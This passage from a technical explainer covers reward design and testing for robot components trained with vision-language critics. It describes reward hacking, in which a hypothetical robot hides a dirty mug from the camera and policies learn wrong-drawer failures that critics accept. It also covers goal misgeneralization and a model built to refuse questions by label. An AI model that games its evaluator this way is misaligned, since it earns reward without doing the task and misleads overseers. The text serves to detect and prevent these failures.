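| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

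A difference of about a quarter of a point in average error was associated with a 40-point difference in success on the first task. This shows that a model good enough to direct a robot may still not be good enough to train one, although these figures do not show how well the newer ER 2 would do.

Average error also counts a score that is one point too high the same as one that is one point too low, although the two affect training differently. A critic that misses successes slows learning, while one that accepts failures rewards the policy for something other than completing the task. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL as the critic for a simulated arm that had to fit a nut onto a peg. Over five training runs, the policy earned more and more reward without ever completing the task. The critic often reported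 success before the nut was on the peg, sometimes as soon as the arm had picked it up.

To fix this, Gumbsch and colleagues reworded the critic's instruction. They cut off a few demonstrations at every time step, so that most clips showed an unfinished task. A second vision-language model then proposed new wordings, and the system kept those that made the critic accept fewer unfinished attempts. For a task that involved moving a can, false acceptances fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of successes the critic recognized also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. Policies trained with the new wording did better, which suggests that reducing false acceptances mattered more than recognizing every success. On a real robot, a policy trained this way to put a lid on a pot did about as well as one trained with a manually defined success signal.

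However, the zero applies only to successful demonstrations that stop too early. None of the clips showed the robot moving the wrong object or hiding the can from the camera, so the result is weak evidence about whether the critic would accept such behaviour.

### How an accurate critic can select a trick

Suppose a critic decides from camera images whether a robot has cleaned a mug. When the robot makes an honest attempt, it succeeds 30% of the time. The critic accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures, so the expected reward for an honest attempt is

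0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.305

The robot could also skip the rinsing and turn the dirty side of the mug away from the camera. This trick never cleans the mug, but the critic accepts it 60% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.60. If both behaviors are available during training, the robot will learn the trick.

A normal accuracy test would give little warning. The critic is right on 93.5% of attempts that don't use the trick, and if one test attempt in a hundred does use it, the critic's accuracy drops only to about 93%. But once training has led the robot to use the trick on every attempt, the critic is right 40% of the time and the robot never cleans a mug.

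Under this critic, a robot that cleaned every mug would earn 0.90, more than the trick earns. But a robot that doesn't use the trick would have to succeed about 65% of the time before it earned more than one that does. If its success rate starts at 30%, training may never raise it that far.

This is an example of low error with high regret, where regret is how much worse the trained policy does, by the intended reward, than the best policy available. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Lukas Fluri and others for the general result that a reward model can have low prediction error and still lead to high regret. This happens because training changes which attempts the critic scores. An error that hardly matters in the test set can become the dominant one once the policy learns to produce attempts that trigger it.

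Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation, 0.83, between a critic's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it in simulation. But accuracy alone cannot show that a particular critic is safe to train against.

In the mug example, training can only select between two fixed strategies. Real training can also make honest attempts more skilful, so success and use of the trick can both become more frequent. Luo and colleagues found this with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. After reinforcement learning with rewards from a critic called Robometer, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's completion signal instead, success rose by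 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

A second critic, RoboReward 8B, had the same problem. The policies trained with Robometer also had it on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials, but only to 10.0% with the completion signal.

An engineer who looked only at the success rate would have seen an improvement. Robometer's overall accuracy looked good too. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, while a useless critic would do so half the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was 53.9%. The overall figure hid this weakness because most of the starting policy's failures made little progress on any drawer and were easy to tell from successes.

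Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a formula for training that rewards high scores but penalizes moving too far from the starting policy. Write π₀(τ) for the probability that the starting policy produces an attempt τ, r(τ) for the critic's score, and β for the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this penalty is

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

Training makes each attempt more or less likely according to its score. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds that of the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common because both scored well above the overall average, even though the failures scored slightly lower than the successes.

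### What potential-based shaping protects

A language model can also play a more limited part, by adding hints to a reward that people trust. Potential-based shaping is a way to do this without changing which policies are best. The potential, Φ(s), might be the model's estimate of how close state s is to completing the task. When the component moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

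F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

To see why this is safe, add up the hints over an episode:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out, as does every later potential except the last. This leaves −Φ(s₀) and a final term that becomes negligible in a long episode. If episodes are short, designers can remove the final term by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. All policies begin in the same state s₀, so the hints change every policy's total by the same amount and don't change which policy is best.

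Potential-based shaping prevents the kind of reward flooding that Wang and colleagues saw. Suppose the potential is 0 at the start and 0.5 near the door. An agent earns 0.5γ by walking to the door and loses 0.5γ, after discounting, by walking back, so repeating the trip earns it nothing.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the underlying theorem in 1999. Hounwanou and colleagues apply it to hybrid systems, using a language model's progress score as the potential, and argue that the result holds whether or not the model is trustworthy. They checked this in a three-state problem with four potentials, and the best policy was the same each time, even though one potential had values up to 20 times the real reward.

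Potential-based shaping guarantees only that bad hints cannot change the best policy for a given base reward. If the base reward depends on water on the mug and ignores dirt, the best policy still leaves the mug dirty. If the base reward comes from a critic that accepts tricks, those tricks still earn reward after shaping.

Shaping also does not correct a wrong subgoal. Suppose the component earns its base reward for completing whatever subgoal the orchestrator sends, and the orchestrator sends "put the mug in the bin". The policy that earns the most reward puts the mug in the bin, and good progress scores may help the component learn this faster. A base reward for the original task alone would avoid this, but the component might then learn to ignore its subgoals.

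Hounwanou and colleagues' formula also has a problem when the subgoal changes. They write the hint as F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), with the old subgoal g in both terms. Suppose the component completes the subgoal "pick up the mug", so its progress score rises from 0 to 1 and it earns γ. The harness then moves on to "rinse the mug", where progress is 0. If the component now drops the mug, it loses nothing, because progress on rinsing is still 0. If the orchestrator then sends "pick up the mug" again, the component can earn another γ, and the cycle can repeat.

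With γ = 0.9, repeating this forever is worth about 4.7. Picking up, rinsing and delivering the mug in three steps, with a base reward of 1 for delivery, is worth about 3.2, so the component does better by dropping the mug. Using the new subgoal g′ in the first term fixes this: F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g). The potentials then cancel across the change of subgoal, and the loop earns nothing.

Even with the correct formula, the theorem describes the best policy, which training may not find. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that bad hints can slow learning by any amount. Their training trial ran without the hints, so it cannot show how well the method works in practice.

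### Separate rewards for what is done and how

People often care about the order of the steps and the way a robot carries them out, as well as the result. They might want the robot to rinse the mug before delivering it, and to keep water off the laptop while rinsing. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, express these two kinds of requirement as separate rewards:

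- The high-level reward, r_H(o⁻, s, o), scores the choice of subtask o in state s after the previous subtask o⁻.
- The low-level reward, r_L(s, o, a), scores each action a while the agent works on subtask o.

An ordinary reward function, r(s, a), depends only on the current state and action. Unless designers add the history to the state, it cannot distinguish a robot that has just rinsed the mug from one that ignored it. It also cannot penalize water near the laptop only during rinsing unless the state includes the current subtask.

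Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o write two-level rewards of this kind for three simulated worlds. In the first, an agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the next, and avoid dangerous areas while carrying them. Among the rewards that still let the agent finish the task, 69% of the two-level ones produced behaviour that fully met the requirements, compared with 12.5% of the ordinary ones. The figures were 62.5% and zero in a household task, and 93% and 10% in a cooking task, where GPT-4o wrote only the high-level reward because the part of the agent that carried out subtasks was fixed in advance. Thirty people who watched videos from the delivery and cooking tasks also rated the two-level agents as better aligned overall.

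The household task shows how an ordinary reward can fail to enforce a requirement. The agent was supposed to avoid a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. GPT-4o's ordinary rewards penalized being near the stool only when the agent picked up or put down an object, so the agent did not avoid it on the way.

In these experiments, reinforcement learning trained the part that chose subtasks and, except in the cooking task, the part that carried them out. In most hybrid systems, the orchestrator is a pretrained language model that is not trained on r_H. Engineers could still use r_H to score its plans, but Qian and colleagues did not test that use. The low-level reward applies more directly to these systems, because training on it encourages the component to keep water off the laptop. Splitting the reward makes it possible to express such requirements, but the language model can still write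 either part incorrectly.

### Checks before training

Before training, the team should choose a measure of success that does not depend on the model that writes or gives the reward. Without one, nobody can tell whether a rising reward means that the system is succeeding more often. In simulation, the measure could be the angle of a drawer or the position of a mug. On a real robot, it could be a reading from a separate sensor or a person's judgement.

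If the reward is code, an engineer can check for reward flooding by scripting and scoring a few simple behaviours, such as standing still, moving back and forth, completing only half the task or repeating one subgoal. If any of these can score higher than finishing the task, the reward needs changing. This check takes minutes, and it would have revealed both the reward for walking in circles and the loop of picking up and dropping the mug.

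For a critic, Luo and colleagues propose a check based on their formula:

1. Run the starting policy without training it.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the critic.
4. Reject the critic if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they can replace.

Which attempts a failure can replace depends on the task. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt. In another task, a robot had to stack one of two cubes, and its starting policy chose between them by position. Stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one, so the researchers compared the scores for those two outcomes. They predicted that training with Robometer would increase wrong-cube stacks in one of three arrangements. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from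 18% to zero in the other two.

The check was right in all nine studies, including seven where the prediction was made before training. A single training run took 5,040 attempts, while the check needed 120 to 512, few enough that a person could label the videos by hand on a real robot.

The wording of the instruction needs testing as well. An engineer can first check that scores for the same videos barely change when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning, and then check that they change a great deal when it names a different object. Robometer failed the second test in the drawer task, giving higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer even when the instruction named the upper one. The first test is also worth running, because rewording alone removed the false acceptances in Gumbsch and colleagues' clips. Some of their best instructions even described a blue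 stick as red, apparently because the critic identified it as red.

If a critic fails, gentler training only delays the problem. Luo and colleagues found a better solution for training in simulation. After each attempt, they returned every object the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those, so an attempt that opened only the wrong drawer looked as if nothing had happened. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points instead of 10.9, and success rose by 14.1 points. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong-cube stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed in the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

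The four-step check can find only tricks that the starting policy already produces. If the robot has never turned the dirty side of a mug away from the camera, there is no such attempt to score. People can fill some of these gaps by staging tricks, for example steering the robot to hide the mug, tip it out of view or bring a clean one from the cupboard. Training can still produce behaviour that nobody thought to stage, so the team should keep measuring success independently and label a fresh sample of attempts at regular intervals. The team should also test the trained component separately, because a policy can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward.

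## Testing whether a reward-trained policy learned the intended goal

A proxy goal earns about as much reward in training as the intended goal, so an engineer has to test the policy in situations where the two goals require different actions to find out which one it learned. Langosco and colleagues published the first experiments of this kind in 2022, using small video games and policies trained only by reinforcement learning. The experiments cannot show how often robots learn proxy goals. Later tests follow the same design.

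### CoinRun, the mazes, and keys and chests

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

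The agent might have learned either of two proxy goals, moving right or reaching the wall. The researchers distinguished between them by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The agent's value function had learned something different. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference. Engineers therefore need to test the value function as well as the policy when a system uses value estimates to choose between actions.

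The first maze experiment replaced the coin with cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. Agents did better as this region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

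During training in the second maze experiment, the goal was a yellow diagonal line at a random place. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between colour and shape. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in the way. Neither choice was wrong, because nobody had decided whether colour or shape mattered. A test like this can show designers that they have yet to make such a decision.

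The agent that gathered surplus keys before opening the remaining chests also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the screen displayed.

Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels in which the coin appeared at a random place. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and moving it in more levels reduced them further. A few situations that separate the goals can therefore help more than many thousands that do not. The original 100,000 levels differed in layout and obstacles, which taught the agent to cope with new levels but not to pursue the coin itself.

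It is hard to predict which feature a policy will learn to pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested each one on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result. Each agent's choices were mostly consistent with a ranking of the objects. For agents trained without distracting objects, scores fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted, in about 90% of the remaining pairs, which object an agent would choose more often.

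The agents trained on one goal and then another kept a preference for features of the first. An engineer who retrains an old component for a new job should therefore test for the old goal too. Brown and Young could predict much of this from an agent's training history. A model they fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But the mazes were simple, and nobody knows yet whether such predictions would work for a robot.

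### How to run a proxy-separation test

Suppose a component has learned by reinforcement to fetch a mug. Start by listing everything that accompanied the mug when the component earned its reward, then build a situation that separates each feature from the goal:

| Feature in training | Test situation | Intended goal | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug was always beside the sink | Put the mug on the table | Goes to the table | Goes to the sink |
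| The mug was the only white object | Offer a blue mug and a white bowl | Takes the mug | Takes the bowl |
| The mug was always the nearest object | Put a glass in front of the mug | Reaches past the glass | Takes the glass |

Changing one feature at a time lets testers identify the cause of a failure. For a component trained to fetch a mug, each test has three possible outcomes: it fetches the mug, it skilfully does something else, or it fumbles. Only the second suggests a wrong goal. As a control, testers can run the component in new kitchens with a white mug in its usual place. If it fumbles there too, it lacks competence, and moving the mug will reveal little about its goal. Langosco and colleagues made the same distinction in CoinRun. They counted agents that died or got stuck on levels with the coin mostly in its usual place, and agents that skipped the coin on levels where it had moved.

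One formal test for telling a wrong goal from a malfunction estimates the probability that a path is goal-directed. In a small grid world with constructed example paths, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 both for paths to the wrong place and for paths to the right place. Mostly random wandering scored 0.0674. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so engineers usually have to classify the outcomes by watching or with a script.

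A success rate also needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels of *CoinRun* with moved coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that kept moving and jumping to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. The agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters, so its success rate doesn't show that it was pursuing the coin. For the mug, the baseline would be how often a robot on its way to the sink happens to pick it up.

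Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to resolve the ambiguity with very little human help. Their algorithm compared old levels with unlabelled new ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand side. A person picked the correct one from a pair of images. After further training with the chosen reward function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard to check, but any team can ask a person to choose between two concrete outcomes.

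Measuring a component's uncertainty cannot replace testing which goal it learned. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied a CoinRun agent that could ask for help when it was unsure of its next action. The agent rarely asked when it encountered a coin in the middle of a level, and mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall. Further tests suggested that its internal state did not represent the coin at all. A robot with a proxy goal may likewise show no sign of doubt as it passes the mug.

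### Average reward and worst-case regret

A proxy-separation test covers only the features that someone thought to list. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied training methods that automatically search for situations that reveal a difference between the proxy and the true goal, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call each arrangement of the environment a level. A level is distinguishing if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall well short on the true goal. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that pursues the proxy perfectly also pursues the true goal perfectly. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, distinguishing levels make up a small share α of the levels in training and a larger share β of those in use.

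Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward over the training levels. The alternative is to minimize the worst regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one. If V(π, θ) is the expected reward of policy π in level θ, its regret is

G(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Suppose component A always goes to the sink, while component B goes to the mug but drops it 2% of the time. Fetching the mug is worth 1, and a perfect component could do it every time:

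| Kitchen | Share of training | A's reward | A's regret | B's reward | B's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug beside the sink | 99% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Mug elsewhere | 1% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A earns an average reward of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 in training and B earns 0.98, so ordinary training selects A. But A's worst-case regret is 1 and B's is 0.02, so minimax regret selects B. If the mug is away from the sink in 90% of the kitchens where people use the robot, A will succeed 10% of the time and B 98%.

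Comparing policies by their lowest reward would not work as well as comparing them by their highest regret. If someone has locked the mug in a cupboard that no component can open, A and B both earn 0, and their lowest rewards are the same. Their regret in that kitchen is also 0, because no policy could do better, so the kitchen does not affect a comparison of their highest regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems about this. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so let ε be how far short of the best it may fall. The first theorem is that, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, ordinary training can end with a policy that fully pursues the proxy if α is no larger than ε. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing ones, so its average loss is at most α. Component A is an example, with an average loss of 0.01. Whether training actually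 ends this way depends on which goal is easier for the policy to learn.

According to the second theorem, a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret will also be within ε of the best possible reward in use, whatever the mix of levels. If the policy can observe everything about a level, an ideal policy would have no regret anywhere, so a policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore in any mix of them. The guarantee doesn't depend on knowing what the proxy is. It is weaker when the policy cannot observe everything, because some regret may then be unavoidable.

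However, the guarantee covers only levels the search can include, and it assumes the reward is correct in each one. If the reward for fetching a mug is wrong whenever the mug is in an unusual place, the search will concentrate on those cases and train the policy on incorrect rewards.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, so reaching the dish was the proxy. The third was a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training drew levels from a fixed mix. The regret-based methods used a second program, the adversary, which kept levels where the policy's estimated regret was high and used them for training. Of these methods, PLR⊥ could only reuse levels that had already come up at random, while ACCEL also made edited copies of them.

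Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. Below these thresholds, the policies still scored well on the proxy in distinguishing levels, which shows they had kept their skills. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal with 1% distinguishing levels.

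The strongest combination was ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret. It was robust in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But the exact calculation came from a program that solved each maze, and an engineer training a real robot seldom has an equivalent. The more practical estimate of regret is the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level minus the reward it earns there now.

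This regret estimate was misleading in the key world, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If it still opens one, its true regret is two chests, but the estimate is zero, so the adversary has no reason to keep the level. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes errors in regret estimates as a fundamental challenge for these methods, and notes that such errors can also steer training towards levels where the agent fails only by chance. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is a more recent attempt to improve the estimates.

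The search must also be able to reach distinguishing levels. When the original mix contained none, the main versions of both methods failed, because PLR⊥ had none to reuse and ACCEL's edits could not create any. A version of ACCEL whose edits could create them succeeded. In the mug example, a program that changes the lighting and furniture but never moves the mug would not help, however long it ran.

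### A language model as critic

A language model might suggest what to move. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this with GPT-4 Turbo in the maze where the cheese stays near a corner. The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained an agent on the ordinary reward for two thirds of a planned 75 million time steps.
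2. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and examples of the agent's behaviour, and asked how training might fail to carry over to new mazes. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the agent could be confusing the cheese with its location.
3. They ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, and GPT-4 Turbo chose the better attempt in each of 1,800 pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, because it tended to favour the second attempt.
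4. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

During training, the cheese could appear in a region around the corner, and the researchers tried ten sizes for this region. In the test mazes, the corrected agent earned more reward than an ordinary agent for seven of the sizes and about the same for the other three. It remained fully competent in the training mazes. When the researchers mixed the new reward equally with the original one, the benefit disappeared for regions smaller than size 4.

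The method did not help when the cheese was always in the same place. The last stage of training still used the original mazes, where an agent that goes to the cheese and one that goes to the corner take the same path, so no reward can favour one over the other. A corrective reward can strengthen the difference between two goals only if they sometimes lead to different behaviour in training.

Continuing to train in the mazes that GPT-4 Turbo suggested, with the ordinary reward for reaching the cheese, would have been simpler. Nait El Barj and Sautory ruled this out because they wanted a method for cases where the true reward is unavailable in new situations or the training environment cannot change. In a simulator, an engineer can often provide the true reward in new situations and change the environment, so the language model is most useful for listing the features to separate.

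GPT-4 Turbo was better at checking paths through a maze than at finding them. It correctly identified whether a path reached the cheese in 77 of 100 cases, where guessing would have given 50, but it solved only 10% of mazes itself. Current models are far more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to how well a critic would perform now.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have extended the experiment directly to a newer language model or a physical robot. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) addresses the related problem of learning a reward from a language model that makes mistakes, but does not test for proxy goals. A model that analyses failed attempts, as Gemini 4 Argon does for Google's robots, may find no failures in the training of a component with a proxy goal, so a team would also have to examine what the component's successful attempts have in common.

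### When an orchestrator chooses the subgoals

In a hybrid system, tests must also separate the intended goal from the orchestrator's habits. Suppose a component learned to wipe tables, and the orchestrator always had the table cleared first. The reward penalized moving anything on the table, but that penalty never applied because there was nothing to move. The component may have learned to push the cloth across the whole surface. The difference between that goal and the intended one would first appear when a new orchestrator asks the component to wipe around a laptop, possibly after the system is deployed in someone's kitchen.

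Testing every sequence of subgoals is rarely possible. A system with 50 subgoals has 2,450 ordered pairs of different subgoals and 117,600 ordered triples. Engineers can start with the sequences that the new orchestrator produces often but that never appeared in training. For each one, they can ask what was always true when the component received a given subgoal in training but is no longer true when it receives that subgoal in the new sequence.

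A policy's behaviour can also come to depend on how a subgoal is worded. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model deliberately built with two ways of responding. One answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while the other did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% but cut accuracy on B questions from 40% to zero, even though the questions were identical apart from the label. Training had selected the first way of responding without removing the model's ability to answer.

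The experiment shows that a model's score can rise in one context while collapsing in another, even though the model has lost no skill. The set-up was artificial, and the model was not controlling a robot. In a hybrid system, the label could be a phrase that only the old orchestrator used.

No published experiment appears to have run a proxy-separation test on a reinforcement-trained policy under a language-model orchestrator. In the closest experiment, *HERAKLES*, Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Mistral 7B, to choose subgoals for a small policy in Crafter, a simple game about collecting materials and making tools. Both models learned by reinforcement at the same time. The language model could choose only subgoals that the policy was likely to achieve, apart from occasional exploration.

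The system did well on some requests it had not trained on. It collected four pieces of wood 91% of the time, close to its 92% rate for collecting one piece, which it had trained on. It made a wooden sword, which it had also not trained on, in 40% of attempts, compared with 47% for a wooden pickaxe, which was in its training. The success rate for the sword varied widely between training runs.

These figures are success rates for the whole system, so they don't show which goal the policy was pursuing when it failed. An agent that made a pickaxe when asked for a sword would count the same as one that wandered off. The successes are also weak evidence about the policy's goals, because the language model could build new tasks out of familiar subgoals. A direct test would keep the policy fixed, have the language model request a familiar subgoal in a situation where pursuing a likely proxy would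 lead to different behavior, and record what the policy did.

Such a test would need to control for sequencing, because components often lose competence when they start where another stopped. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) measured this in components trained by imitation. The skills succeeded 79% of the time on average when each began from its usual starting position. In some of the worst sequences, however, success fell from 88.5% after the first skill to 34.3% after the second and 7.6% after the third. The robot had encountered unfamiliar positions, and nothing suggests it was pursuing another goal.

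For reward-trained components, *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) reduces this problem by training each skill from states where the previous one ended successfully. It also compares each skill's success in the sequence with its success alone. Training skills this way makes a fixed sequence more reliable but ties each skill to the one before it. If the orchestrator can change the order, tests also need to separate the order from the intended goal.

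A gate could block subgoals that the component is unlikely to achieve. Carta and colleagues trained a predictor of success for this purpose, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that rejecting bad targets can reduce goal misgeneralization in planning agents that don't use a language model. But if the predictor is trained only on empty tables, its training data has no examples of the component pushing a laptop off a table, so the data should also include the results of proxy-separation tests.

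Minimax regret training could in principle cover hybrids too, if the adversary chose the subgoal and the preceding sequence as well as the room's layout. This would require a correct reward for every combination. The guarantee also would not cover subgoals outside the adversary's search, and an orchestrator that writes free text can always produce such subgoals.

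## Testing whether a component follows the orchestrator's instructions

An orchestrator can send the right subgoal and the robot can still carry out a different task, because the component may choose its movements mainly from the camera image. To check for this with a counterfactual instruction test, the engineer keeps the scene the same, changes the instruction and sees whether the robot's actions change as they should. Almost all the evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which learned mainly by imitation.

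Suppose a VLA learned in a kitchen where a mug and a bowl always stood beside the sink, and every demonstrator rinsed the mug. A high success rate on "rinse the mug" in that kitchen does not show that the words had any effect. Other requests do:

| Change | What a component that uses the instruction does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the instruction or replace it with nonsense | Succeeds no more often than a guess would | The scene alone selects the task |
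| Ask for the bowl in the same scene | Goes to the bowl | The scene, or a remembered place, outweighs the request |
| Swap the mug and the bowl, and still ask for the mug | Goes to the mug in its new place | The arm returns to a remembered place |
| Reword the request without changing its meaning | Makes the same movements | Behaviour depends on particular phrases |

### Success without instructions

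In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one vision-language-action model (VLA) in the usual way and another with every instruction hidden. On 24 simulated household tasks, the model without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, and the ordinary model 47.8%. The ordinary model could therefore have ignored its instructions and succeeded almost as often, though this result does not prove that it did.

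They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that many teams use to train and test VLAs. In three of its four parts, each scene is paired with only one task, and the model without instructions scored 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0%, close to the ordinary model's 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0%. In the fourth part, LIBERO-Goal, it scored 9.8%, while the ordinary model scored 97.4%. Ten tasks share one scene there, so a robot without the instruction has about a one in ten chance of choosing the right task.

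In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by hiding the instruction from models already trained with it. Across LIBERO, success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for its predecessor π0. A nonsense instruction can have as little effect as a missing one. In one example from *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot given the instruction "xxx" still picked up the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket, as it had in training.

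### Why the words add nothing

Write v for the camera image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the demonstrated movements. The information that the instruction adds about the movements, once the image is known, is

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is how uncertain, in bits, someone who sees only the scene v would be about the instruction ℓ. If half the demonstrations in the kitchen show rinsing the mug and half show putting the bowl away, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If 99% show rinsing the mug, it is about 0.08 bits, and if all of them do, it is zero. H(ℓ | v) is also the most information the instruction can add to the scene about what the model should do.

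*APT* (2026) shows that a policy that uses only images can come within H(ℓ | v) of the lowest training loss that a policy using both images and instructions could reach. The image-only policy is also simpler, so training tends towards it. The same kind of coincidence misled the agent in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level.

Lian and colleagues' bound shows that ordinary imitation gives a model little incentive to depend on its instructions when the scene predicts them. It does not support their stronger conclusion that imitation cannot teach this dependence. A model may also keep some dependence from its earlier training on language and images. Architecture matters too. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that VLAs trained on the same data can differ in how readily they adopt visual shortcuts.

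Further training can also weaken a model's dependence on instructions. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) warns that extensive fine-tuning on one benchmark can raise a model's score while making it less sensitive to instructions. A team that fine-tunes a general VLA for one kitchen should therefore repeat the counterfactual test afterwards.

### A new request in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark for this, LIBERO-CF, which gives 50 new but feasible tasks in LIBERO's scenes. They recorded how often each model completed the requested task, and how often it completed the task it had learned in that scene:

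| Model | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

A success rate alone would not have shown the information in the second column. The robots usually performed a task well, but it was the wrong one. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports the same behaviour in individual trials, such as a robot that moved the butter when the instruction named the tomato sauce.

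Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, tested which parts of an instruction a model fails to follow. Their π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on 40 original LIBERO tasks and 21.4% on 59 tasks with changed instructions in the same scenes. When the new instruction named a different object to pick up, the model succeeded in 29.3% of trials. When it named a different place to put the object, the model failed all 260 trials. Hou and Zhao also cite an audit of vision-language-action (VLA) training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique, so a model gets little practice at telling instructions apart.

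### Words that lead to the wrong place

Some models respond strongly to the instruction but link it to a location from training instead of the object it names. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this instruction shortcut from a scene shortcut. Suppose that in one training scene the task was always to pick up a mug on the left, and in another it was to pick up a bowl on the right. The test uses the mug scene, with the bowl at the back of the table, and asks for the bowl. A robot with a scene shortcut goes left to the mug, while one with an instruction shortcut goes right, where the bowl stood in the other scene. A robot reaches to the back only if it locates the bowl in the current image.

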